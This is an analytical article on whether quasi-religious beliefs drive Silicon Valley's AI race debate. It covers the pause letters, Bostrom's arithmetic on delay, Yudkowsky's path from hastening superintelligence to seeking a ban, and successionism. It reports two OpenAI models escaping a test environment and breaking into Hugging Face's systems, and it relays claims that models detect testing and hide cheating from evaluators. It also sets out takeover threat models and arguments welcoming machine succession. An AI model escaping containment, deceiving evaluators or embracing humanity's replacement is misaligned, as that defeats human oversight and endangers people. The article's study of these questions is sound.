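# Religious and ideological motives in Silicon Valley's debate over racing to build AI

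## The debate over speed, and what makes a belief quasi-religious

People who build, fund and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it should advance. Some favour racing, which means developing more capable AI as fast as possible, usually to get ahead of a rival company or country. Others favour restraint, which means slowing, pausing, setting conditions on or banning that development. Two thresholds come up often in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work, although definitions vary. A superintelligence would be far more capable than any person in nearly every field.

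Many participants also hold views about where AI will lead, and some of those views look much like religious ones. They expect a sudden and total transformation of the world (scholars call this millenarian), an end to ageing and death, or the extinction of humanity. Some critics conclude that such beliefs drive the race, and others say the same of the people who want to stop it. Either claim may be right about particular people, but it can also be a way to avoid answering an opponent, since money, rivalry and ordinary evidence already explain a lot of what the industry does.

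Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* describes accelerationists as mostly believing that the risk of extinction is low and that unregulated development will bring about a utopia. They mostly want governments to leave them alone. But a company can race without holding these beliefs. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports two practical reasons for racing: a long-held view that a pause would give China the advantage, and the fear that a laboratory slowing down alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. Competition pushes companies towards speed whether or not anybody argues for it, which is perhaps why the debate's best-known public documents come from advocates of restraint.

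### Three public appeals

The earliest of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while developers and outside experts wrote shared safety protocols. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Work on AI in general could go on. The letter also cited OpenAI's own statement that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and argued that this point had arrived.

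Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) put Elon Musk in its headline, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, advertised the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari as signers of its call for a pause. The institute's count of signers later reached 31,810, but no leading laboratory paused. The count may be inflated because anyone could add a name online, and ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* reported that some supposed signers denied any involvement.

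The same institute went much further on 22 October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signatories. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), adds a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Clergy and religious leaders had therefore joined the debate themselves, although the reasons Moore and Kim gave in the press release were mostly ones an atheist could share. Both wanted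 AI that cures disease or relieves suffering, but not machines that nobody can control.

Even the signers interpret their short text differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell told the institute that it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban in the usual sense. The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said this meant that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow from the poll, because a person may want regulation and still want the United States to get there before China.

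Employees of the AI companies made the third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the full text of the appeal. The signers warn that their employers may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They want the US government to support joint work with other countries on technical and political ways to control how fast automated AI research advances, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

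akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from launch day, counted 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous; by early August Willison (2026) gave 1,324. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety Anca Dragan, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Seniority was the striking thing about the list. As a share of staff the signers were few: one count that Mowshowitz passes on, with headcounts from LinkedIn, gives 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind.

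The text was deliberately weak. Mowshowitz, who admires it, thinks its drafters said about as much as they could without losing signatures, and left the dangers vague so that people with different fears could sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, called it "softpedaling". He objected in particular to the phrase about realizing AI's potential, which he thinks presents a likely catastrophe as a good thing that needs some care. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a blunter appeal, in which the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI told the laboratories that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

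The signature reveals little about the signer's motives. One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed while looking forward to a galaxy with a "pantheon of artificial superintelligences" and telling accelerationist followers that they shared a wish to eliminate death. Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, signed because he thinks the AI race is deadly and people must slow it to survive. Dean Ball, a third OpenAI signer, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Only viemccoy's reasons sound at all religious.

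### Two ways to call a belief religious

*Reflections on the Concept of Religion*, a chapter on the sociology of religion, acknowledges that scholars have no generally accepted definition of religion and proposes one that combines two older approaches. For the AI debate, keeping the two approaches separate is more useful because they give different answers about what counts as religious.

One approach defines religion by what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* credits the most influential version of this approach to the anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor, who in 1871 minimally defined religion as "belief in spiritual beings". For talk about AI, the test has to be a little wider than Tylor's and cover belief in a god or something very like one, in a life after death, or in a preordained end of history. A doctrine of how history ends and what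 comes after is called an eschatology.

The other approach, classically associated with the sociologist Émile Durkheim, defines religion by its function. Durkheim considered the idea of religion inseparable from the idea of a church, which made religion an "eminently collective thing" (in the translation quoted in the encyclopedia article *Religion*). According to McCutcheon, Durkheim saw religion as something people do together with their bodies, whereas Tylor saw it as something an individual does with the mind. Under the functional approach, one asks whether a belief gives its holders' lives meaning and a mission, whether it binds them into a community, and whether they try to convert others.

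Each test has a familiar weakness. A strict content test may exclude forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter, while a loose function test counts political parties, football supporters and any start-up whose staff believe in the product as religious.

The content and function tests can give very different results, as a church that worshipped AI shows. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, registered Way of the Future with the US tax authorities as a religious body. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes its stated purpose as the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told an interviewer that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human could hardly be called anything but a god. If anything in Silicon Valley passes the content test,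 this church does, though a purist might object that a computer is not a spirit. It fails the function test. According to The Independent, it never had a physical location and did not appear to hold regular meetings or rituals, and The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* remarks that Levandowski closed "doors that never opened". He gave the remaining $175,172 to a civil rights fund. In 2023 he announced a revival and claimed a couple of thousand followers, which might change the result on function, but nobody else has counted them.

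The opposite combination is more common. The philosopher Émile Torres left evangelical Christianity and then took up transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body, mind and lifespan. Torres, who with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the label TESCREAL for seven futurist ideologies, says transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". The phrase describes the role transhumanism played in Torres's life, and it would also apply to someone who expected no machine god.

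"Quasi-religious" is the usual term for a secular belief that serves some of the functions of religion, such as promising salvation, foretelling an end or assigning a sacred mission. The term draws on both tests, so anyone who uses it should explain which one a given belief passes. Calling a belief quasi-religious also doesn't settle whether it is true. A forecast of superintelligence could give its holders a mission and a circle of friends and still be correct.

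Vocabulary is also a poor guide to whether a belief is quasi-religious. The Associated Press' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* collects statements by eight people, and most either contain no religious words or use them to describe someone else. Tegmark calls the heads of four AI companies "modern-day prophets"; Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says others in the industry talk as if they were creating God. The remarks by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman contain no religious terms. Only the investor Peter Thiel ties his own view to the Bible.

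### Where the expectation came from

Most of these beliefs rest on an idea published in 1965 by I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, it could design better machines than people can, those could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Engineers now call this process recursive self-improvement, and it is what worried the signers of July 2026. The argument contains nothing supernatural, though one can dispute it, for instance by denying that each improvement makes the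 next one easier.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted in a 1993 paper that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He popularised the word "singularity" for the supposed point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow or predict.

Around the same time, the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle formed around the philosopher Max More and the magazine *Extropy*, built a way of life around such expectations. They discussed AI, copying minds into computers, settling other planets and freezing the dead for later revival. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, took part in their email list. The function test begins to apply here, since the Extropians had written principles,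 gatherings and a shared hope.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea of the singularity and predicted it for 2045. He expects humans to merge with AI and become a million times more powerful. According to Epstein, he takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day, hoping to live to see it. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who equates the singularity with the resurrection of the dead, told Epstein that he differs from Kurzweil, who would say that God does not exist "yet".

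The historian David Noble looked for older roots in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), arguing that Western inventors never separated their work from Christian hopes as completely as they supposed. In his account, medieval monks began to treat the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost, and this hope passed down through Francis Bacon and the early scientists to the builders of nuclear weapons, spacecraft and AI. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower claim in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and found in both a world split between good and bad, distress at living in it as it is, and the expectation of a new world where the faithful receive purified bodies, which in the modern version are digital.

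Geraci's comparison is persuasive for the authors he chose, but it fits much less well with Good's argument, which is the part that engineers now cite. Such parallels are also limited because any prediction of very large and sudden change, whatever its grounds, will resemble an apocalypse in outline, even a warning about an approaching asteroid. Histories like Noble's show that a hope was available to the people who took up AI, but showing that it moved a particular person requires evidence about that person.

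### Why a vast future does not settle the question of speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why people who expect paradise need not want to get there quickly, and its reasoning has influenced the debate ever since.

He starts with the case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. With technologies that engineers have at least sketched, the resources around each star might support 10⁴² computer operations per second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human lives for every century in which a civilization uses those stars. Each second of delay therefore loses about 10²⁹ possible lives. Readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person may count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, and the loss is still more than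 ten trillion possible lives a second. On these figures, bringing the future forward by one second would do more good than any charity could.

Then Bostrom reverses the conclusion. Delay costs a little of the future, but extinction costs all of it. Let *T* be the number of years that the settled future would last, each worth the same, and let *p* be the probability that humanity gets there. The expected value is *pT*. Suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the probability by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

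(*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, or *d* = 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion and survival is already nearly certain, *d* comes to ten million years; if the chance of survival is 50%, *d* is nearly twenty million. Bostrom's own figure is "over 10 million years". Since nobody is proposing a pause that long, he advises utilitarians, who want to maximize total well-being, to put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict. Later writers absorbed this lesson. According to the entry *Astronomical waste* on the effective altruists' forum, they now mostly use the phrase for the cost of never reaching the stars, though Bostrom coined it for the cost of reaching them late.

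The reversal depends on some premises, and a believer in the same vast future can reject any of them. One is that distant years count as much as near ones. If their value shrinks by 3% a year, the same calculation for a humanity almost sure to survive justifies a delay of about four months for each percentage point of risk removed, instead of ten million years. Another premise is that delay lowers the risk. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the risk may rise, in which case racing is the better choice by Bostrom's own arithmetic. Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the accelerationist movement known as e/acc, holds that failing to accelerate is the real existential danger.

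Bostrom himself examined the premise about whose lives count. Towards the end of the 2003 paper, he considers people who care only about those already alive or certain to exist, and who therefore don't count the trillions of possible lives. They still have a reason to favour speed, because the sooner the new world arrives, the more people living today might survive to enjoy it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies numbers to this view. It assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

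The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the defeat of ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give a limit of one third. Bostrom does not recommend launching at 97%. Once he allows for safety research that improves with time, a delay is often best in his model, typically of a few years at most. For many settings he suggests moving fast to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that he was exploring one moral perspective and would not claim that it was the correct one, all things considered.

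So one philosopher, holding the same expectations about what technology could bring, found that one view of whose lives matter gives safety near-absolute priority and another gives a strong reason for haste.

### Four questions to ask of each person

A person's eschatology therefore doesn't establish their position on speed. Each case requires asking what the person expects to happen and how soon, what they say follows from it for the pace of AI development, and what they then did with their money, their company or their vote. Their actions matter because many people who warn about the race also work in it, including more than a thousand who signed in July 2026.

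Finally, motives other than quasi-religious belief could explain the conduct. People who build quickly may want profit, fear China or enjoy the work, and those who call for rules may hope to burden a competitor. People also sometimes respond to events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes Altman as a leading proponent of acceleration, but quotes him as saying, after his company's models had broken into Hugging Face, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The security breach is enough to explain that remark without reference to religion.

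## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from hastening superintelligence to asking for a ban

In his late teens and early twenties, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted people to build a superintelligence as soon as they could, and today he wants an international treaty that forbids it. His forecast has changed much less than his advice. Since 1996 he has expected that people will create minds far smarter than themselves and that those minds will decide what happens to the Earth.

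### The case for hurry

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an autobiographical post from September 2008, Yudkowsky recalls that his parents raised him in the Jewish religion and that he was nearly an atheist by the age of eleven. Some years after that, he came across the singularity in a book by Vinge and immediately decided how he would spend his life. In November 1996, aged 17, he announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" to an email list. The announcement, *Sites* (1996), included his "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the singularity as fast as possible.

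He reconstructed the reasoning behind this slogan, as it stood in 1997, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning. Let *q* be the probability that it does, and let *V* be the value that an action would then have. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of any action is

*qV* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *qV*.

The young Yudkowsky argued that people could ignore the possibility that life is meaningless and act as if it has a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so people should build a superintelligence that could. To anyone who feared that the machine would kill everybody, he replied that either this would be the right thing to do, or there was no right thing to do, in which case nobody could object to building it.

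He took this literally. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the same list that he was still sure the superintelligent "Powers" would be ethical but no longer sure that this would save anyone, since they might take people apart for their atoms simply because it was efficient. "Is it so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", he asked. He added that his dedication to the singularity hardly depended on whether the odds of such outcomes were 0% or 90%.

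*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000; revised 2001) gave more practical reasons for haste, which readers could accept without sharing this philosophy. Yudkowsky argued that someone would eventually create either a superintelligence or a weapon based on nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) that could end the human race. A superintelligence could at least have a conscience, so it should come first. Delay would also mean that people then alive, including his four grandparents, would die of old age. The case for haste in Bostrom's 2026 model rests on the same consideration. Yudkowsky also argued that bans would backfire by leaving the key technologies to rogue states and terrorists working in secret. He opposed regulating even nanotechnology, which he feared most, because a law against one technology would prepare the way for laws against AI.

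Yudkowsky acted on his own advice. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed an institution to bring about the Singularity, and his announcement of the plan, *SITE* (2000), gave 2010 as the target date. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000.

### What changed his mind

In the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky blames the whole episode on his assumption that superintelligence would imply "supermorality". As a child he had heard adults play down intelligence in favour of experience and wisdom, and he concluded that they did not understand intelligence. When somebody later asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he thought that person was making the same mistake. He reasoned that his own ethics had come from thinking hard, so a mind that thought better would have better ethics.

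By 2008 he had found the gap in his 1997 argument, which allowed only that the machine would do right or that right does not exist. He had imagined "should" as a kind of force that would move any mind able to work out what it ought to do. But a mind may understand perfectly well what people mean by "right" and want something else, so a machine could kill everyone without caring that it was wrong to do so.

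Yudkowsky warned that he did not trust his own reconstruction of how his views had changed. His 1998 message supports it, however, since he wrote there explicitly that the Powers would be ethical. By the time he revised the *Principles* in April 2001, his view had partly changed. He still thought it "probably true" that a superintelligence would be super-ethical, but he now called it unknown whether this would mean kindness or love in any human sense. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published the same year, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something the builders would have to design into the AI.

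For some years after that, he still wanted to build superintelligence himself, provided he could do it properly. He thought a small group might solve the problem of controlling it before anyone else built something dangerous. The institute came to describe its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). He had stopped trying to hasten superintelligence because his view of morality changed, but he asked for a ban only after he also lost confidence that anyone would solve the control problem in time.

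### Four steps to extinction

The argument that he now makes for a ban has four steps, and he has defended some of them for two decades.

The first is rapid self-improvement, which he took from I. J. Good. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. In a toy model, each unit of improvement allows the machine to find *k* further units. The total gain is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) as long as *k* is below one. The total is twice the first gain if *k* is 0.5 and ten times the first gain if *k* is 0.9. If *k* stays at one or above, improvement continues until something else runs out, such as chips or electricity.

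Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has disputed this step the longest. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a shared blog in 2008, and their exchange fills most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson accepts that machines will probably surpass people at nearly every mental task eventually. He rejects what he calls a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources goes from weak to overwhelming within weeks. A wiki article titled *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him rejecting it again in 2014. If capability instead grows gradually across many companies, the danger remains, but people get more warning because the companies can observe failures while the machines are still weak enough to correct.

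The second step is that a highly intelligent machine can have almost any goal, which is the opposite of what Yudkowsky believed in 1997. *Magical Categories*, another of his 2008 posts, explains how programmers could give an AI a bad goal by accident. In its example, they show an AI pictures of smiling people as examples of what to bring about, and pictures of frowns, cats and boats as examples of what not to. An enormous number of concepts fit those examples equally well. The AI may have learned one that also covers microscopic smiley faces made of molecules, and the programmers would not find out while the AI was too weak to make any. Modern systems are more sophisticated, but Yudkowsky thinks the problem has got worse, because developers now adjust hundreds of billions of numbers that they cannot interpret.

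From there he argues that a machine with most goals would kill people, even if it didn't hate them. People are made of atoms and live on a planet full of resources, and very few goals are best achieved by leaving those atoms and resources alone. Yudkowsky had already made this point in 1998, when he was in favour of building superintelligence and thought that an ethical machine might have good reason to kill people.

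In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published on 13 April 2026, Yudkowsky gives the most attention to the last step, that there will be no second try. Engineers normally learn by failing, but methods that control a weak AI may stop working on a much stronger one, and nobody can find out which ones without building it. A superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people would hide this until it was able to do so. As evidence that such concealment is possible, Yudkowsky points out that recent models can often detect when someone is testing them, and sometimes hide cheating from the evaluator.

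Few critics deny that something can be intelligent without having good intentions, since some people are. Three other claims are more open to dispute: that AI will improve itself quickly, that humanity will get no second chance, and that training will fail badly enough to kill everybody. A machine that learned human values imperfectly might still have some use for humans. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky's 2025 book calls its logic creative and its prose persuasive but finds the central thesis unproven, because it depends on unresolved questions.

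Yudkowsky's confidence is a further issue. He reportedly puts the probability of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction above 99%, while the median respondent in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024 put it at 5%. If the four steps are separate and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only 41%. To reach 99%, each would need to be about 99.7% certain. His partial answer is that many things could go wrong and any one of them would be enough, which strengthens the last step but not the first. Still, someone who believed the survey's 5% could support a treaty for the same reason that people support treaties on nuclear weapons.

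### The ban

Yudkowsky took his case to the general public in March 2023 with a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. It appeared a week after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, which he thought was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also asked them to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange, and dismissed talk of an arms race as foolish because everyone would lose. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares and published in 2025, makes the same argument at book length.

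His institute has since drafted a treaty. As he summarises it, governments would gather the expensive specialised chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. The treaty would set the limit on AI development well short of superintelligence, because nobody knows how much further development can safely go.

Yudkowsky insists on a treaty because he thinks partial measures are useless. He argues that closing one coal plant slightly improves the climate, but closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because the other 95% would produce the same result a little later. In his view, a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California. He made this argument when politicians asked for his opinion of a national ban on new data centres, and they later added a rule against exporting chips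 to countries without similar regulations. He thinks his advice may have contributed to the change.

He bases his case against private violence on the same reasoning, and set it out days after someone attacked Altman's home. He argues that attacking one executive or company can't stop the industry, because others would take over the work. Only force that applies everywhere could stop it, and people accept such force when they can predict and avoid it, as they can with a law. He therefore wants governments to state the threat plainly in advance. North Korea, for example, should know that the United States and China would destroy an unmonitored data centre with conventional weapons. He rightly complains that opponents misrepresent him as wanting to "nuke" data centres, but he does openly ask governments to run some risk of nuclear war.

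The best objections to all this come from his own *Principles*, where he warned in 2000 that outlawing a technology only hands it to outlaws, and that the coercion needed for a long delay would make the outcome worse. He now replies that treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without the world dictatorship that many people in the 1940s and 1950s thought was the only way to keep every country from acquiring them. Great powers that hated each other cooperated because none of them wanted a nuclear war. He now thinks they share a similar interest in avoiding superintelligence, since it would kill whoever built it along with everyone else. He could not have argued this in 2000, because he then thought the first superintelligence might well be a blessing regardless of who made it.

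The precedent is weaker than he suggests, though. The nuclear regime let the existing powers keep their weapons, whereas his treaty would have to stop those leading in AI. It also failed to stop some countries from getting the bomb, including North Korea, which by his own estimate has about 50. The world has survived those failures so far, but if Yudkowsky is right that there is no second try with superintelligence, a ban on it would have to work without a single failure.

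### An influence on the other side

Some of the people Yudkowsky now wants to stop became interested in AGI partly through him. Religion News Service reports that Altman has written that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. According to press accounts, Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Thiel had also given money to the Singularity Institute, and has since named Yudkowsky in his lectures on the Antichrist.

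Legg explained his reasoning two years before he co-founded DeepMind, in the comments under Yudkowsky (2008), *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anyone who tried to solve safety without a concrete AGI design would miss important things. He also thought solving it would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race and have no effect on the future. Yudkowsky answered that other researchers kept telling him someone else would take the prize if he delayed, but they had not understood even the basic problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers". Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in getting somewhere faster if the plan ends in destruction.

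Yudkowsky and Legg both believed that AGI was possible and would matter enormously. They disagreed about whether a careful group that finished second could do any good, and Legg's position requires no faith beyond what he shared with Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky probably helped the race along by persuading ambitious readers, through his writing, that superintelligence would be the most important invention in history. Some of them were then unwilling to leave building it to others.

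It is harder to say how far Yudkowsky is responsible. Altman's compliment is also a convenient thing to say about a critic. Yudkowsky argues that no individual matters much to the course of AI, and that Google would replace Hassabis if he tried to shut DeepMind down. If he is right, someone else would probably have made the introductions.

### The charge of religion

The best-known insult for the singularity, "the rapture for nerds", comes from the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod and refers to the belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven and leave everybody else behind. The science journalist John Horgan repeated it in 2008 and called the singularity a religious vision, not a scientific one. Later, introducing the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he cited Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis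 Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, as examples of smart people with preposterous beliefs. The comparison expresses Horgan's reaction to the beliefs but does not weaken the four steps.

The charge is nevertheless well-founded against the young Yudkowsky. The *Principles* offer the possibility of "Apotheosis", in which every human being grows without limit and lives forever, and this comes close to passing even the content test. His beliefs almost certainly pass the function test. He wrote that he could look any abused child or cancer patient in the eye because he was working to end all suffering permanently, and that this had freed him from the ordinary guilt of living in a rich country. From 1999 he also had a mailing list of people who shared his mission.

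Yudkowsky was aware of the resemblance at the time and tried to guard against it. The *Principles* call the singularity a "natural, non-mystical" event and deny that they are articles of faith. People who equated the singularity with Armageddon could join if they mostly kept quiet about that belief and kept their theology out of the engineering. He also rejected the idea behind MacLeod's joke, that only a select group would be saved. Singularitarians had to be willing to share the fate of humanity as a whole, and he was confident that people's convictions would make no difference to who was saved.

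His essay "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" (2007) addresses the social side of the charge and concedes much of it. Any group with a shared purpose, he argues, tends to drift towards treating members as superior and doubters as enemies, however good the purpose, just as a refrigerator warms up without power. The relevant question is therefore how hard a group works against the drift, and finding some cultish behaviour does not show that the group's ideas are false. That is logically correct, but it does not tell an outsider whether Yudkowsky's own followers have worked hard enough.

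Émile Torres more specifically accuses transhumanists like Yudkowsky of favouring human extinction. In response, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan told Religion News Service that Yudkowsky is "one of the most profoundly anti-death people" they have ever met. Each can find support in Yudkowsky's writing, though from different dates. In 1998 he was prepared to see humanity die for something greater, and in 2026 he ended his essay on law by hoping to save everyone, including Altman.

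Phil Goetz, another commenter on the 2008 post where Legg had written, compared Yudkowsky's reasoning to Pascal's wager, which says that one should be a Christian because even a tiny chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Goetz thought Yudkowsky was making the same bet with the destruction of the universe in place of hell. Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal gives no strong reason to think Christianity likelier than an opposite religion that saves only unbelievers, whereas people who worry about AI do have reasons for expecting one outcome over another. The comparison also fails because Pascal's argument is designed to work at very low probabilities, while Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds a superintelligence.

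Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that the belief is an ordinary one about how the world works. People in 1945 who thought that nuclear weapons would eventually be used if every country had them did not regard this as a creed. They were afraid for their families, and they began negotiating. But they had seen what the bomb did to two cities, while the evidence for Yudkowsky's fear consists of arguments and the behaviour of machines much weaker than the ones he fears.

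## Larry Page, Elon Musk and the idea of machines as humanity's successors

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for machines to replace humanity. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1998, when he was prepared to see humanity die for something greater, but he later gave it up. Some well-known AI researchers have defended successionism in public. Larry Page, who co-founded Google and was running it when it bought DeepMind, defended it in private, according to people who heard him. Elon Musk has told a court that OpenAI exists because Page insulted him during an argument about this subject.

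### From "mind children" to AI succession

Hans Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the view its most lasting image in *Mind Children* (1988), where he called intelligent machines the children of human minds. He thought people would benefit from the machines' work for a while, but then the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes and humanity would fade away like an aged parent. He did not regard this as a disaster, because the machines would carry human culture forward without the limits of human bodies, and people who wanted to go along could copy their minds into computers. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) credits the book with inspiring a generation of "digital utopians", his name for people who expect superhuman AI and think it almost certain to be good.

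Comparing machines to children makes the replacement of humanity sound gentler than it is. Parents expect their children to outlive them, and the family continues after the parents die, but if machines replace humanity, there will be no more human children.

Richard Sutton has made the case more systematically. He is a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) reports that he urged researchers to understand intelligence well enough to "create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that the change will come whether people want it or not:

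1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or AI-augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. Including augmented humans makes his conclusion easier to accept but also weaker, since a person with a computer implant has not obviously replaced humanity.

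The first step matters most, because if people could agree to stop, they might do so before the third. But people can agree to ban something without agreeing on how to run the world, as rival powers did with nuclear weapons, the precedent Yudkowsky relies on. The fourth step is also doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people do not usually govern the rest. Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would differ from people about as much as people differ from other animals, and people did take over the planet. Yudkowsky would accept this, along with the second and third steps. He and Sutton make nearly the same forecast, but Yudkowsky wants a treaty to prevent that outcome, while Sutton wants people to be proud of it.

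### Is an inevitable successor a good one?

Even if all four steps are true, they do not make succession good. Everyone now alive will eventually die, but few people see that as a reason to welcome death. Sutton sometimes seems to conclude that succession is good anyway. His abstract for the talk *The future of AI* presents AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, and concludes that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

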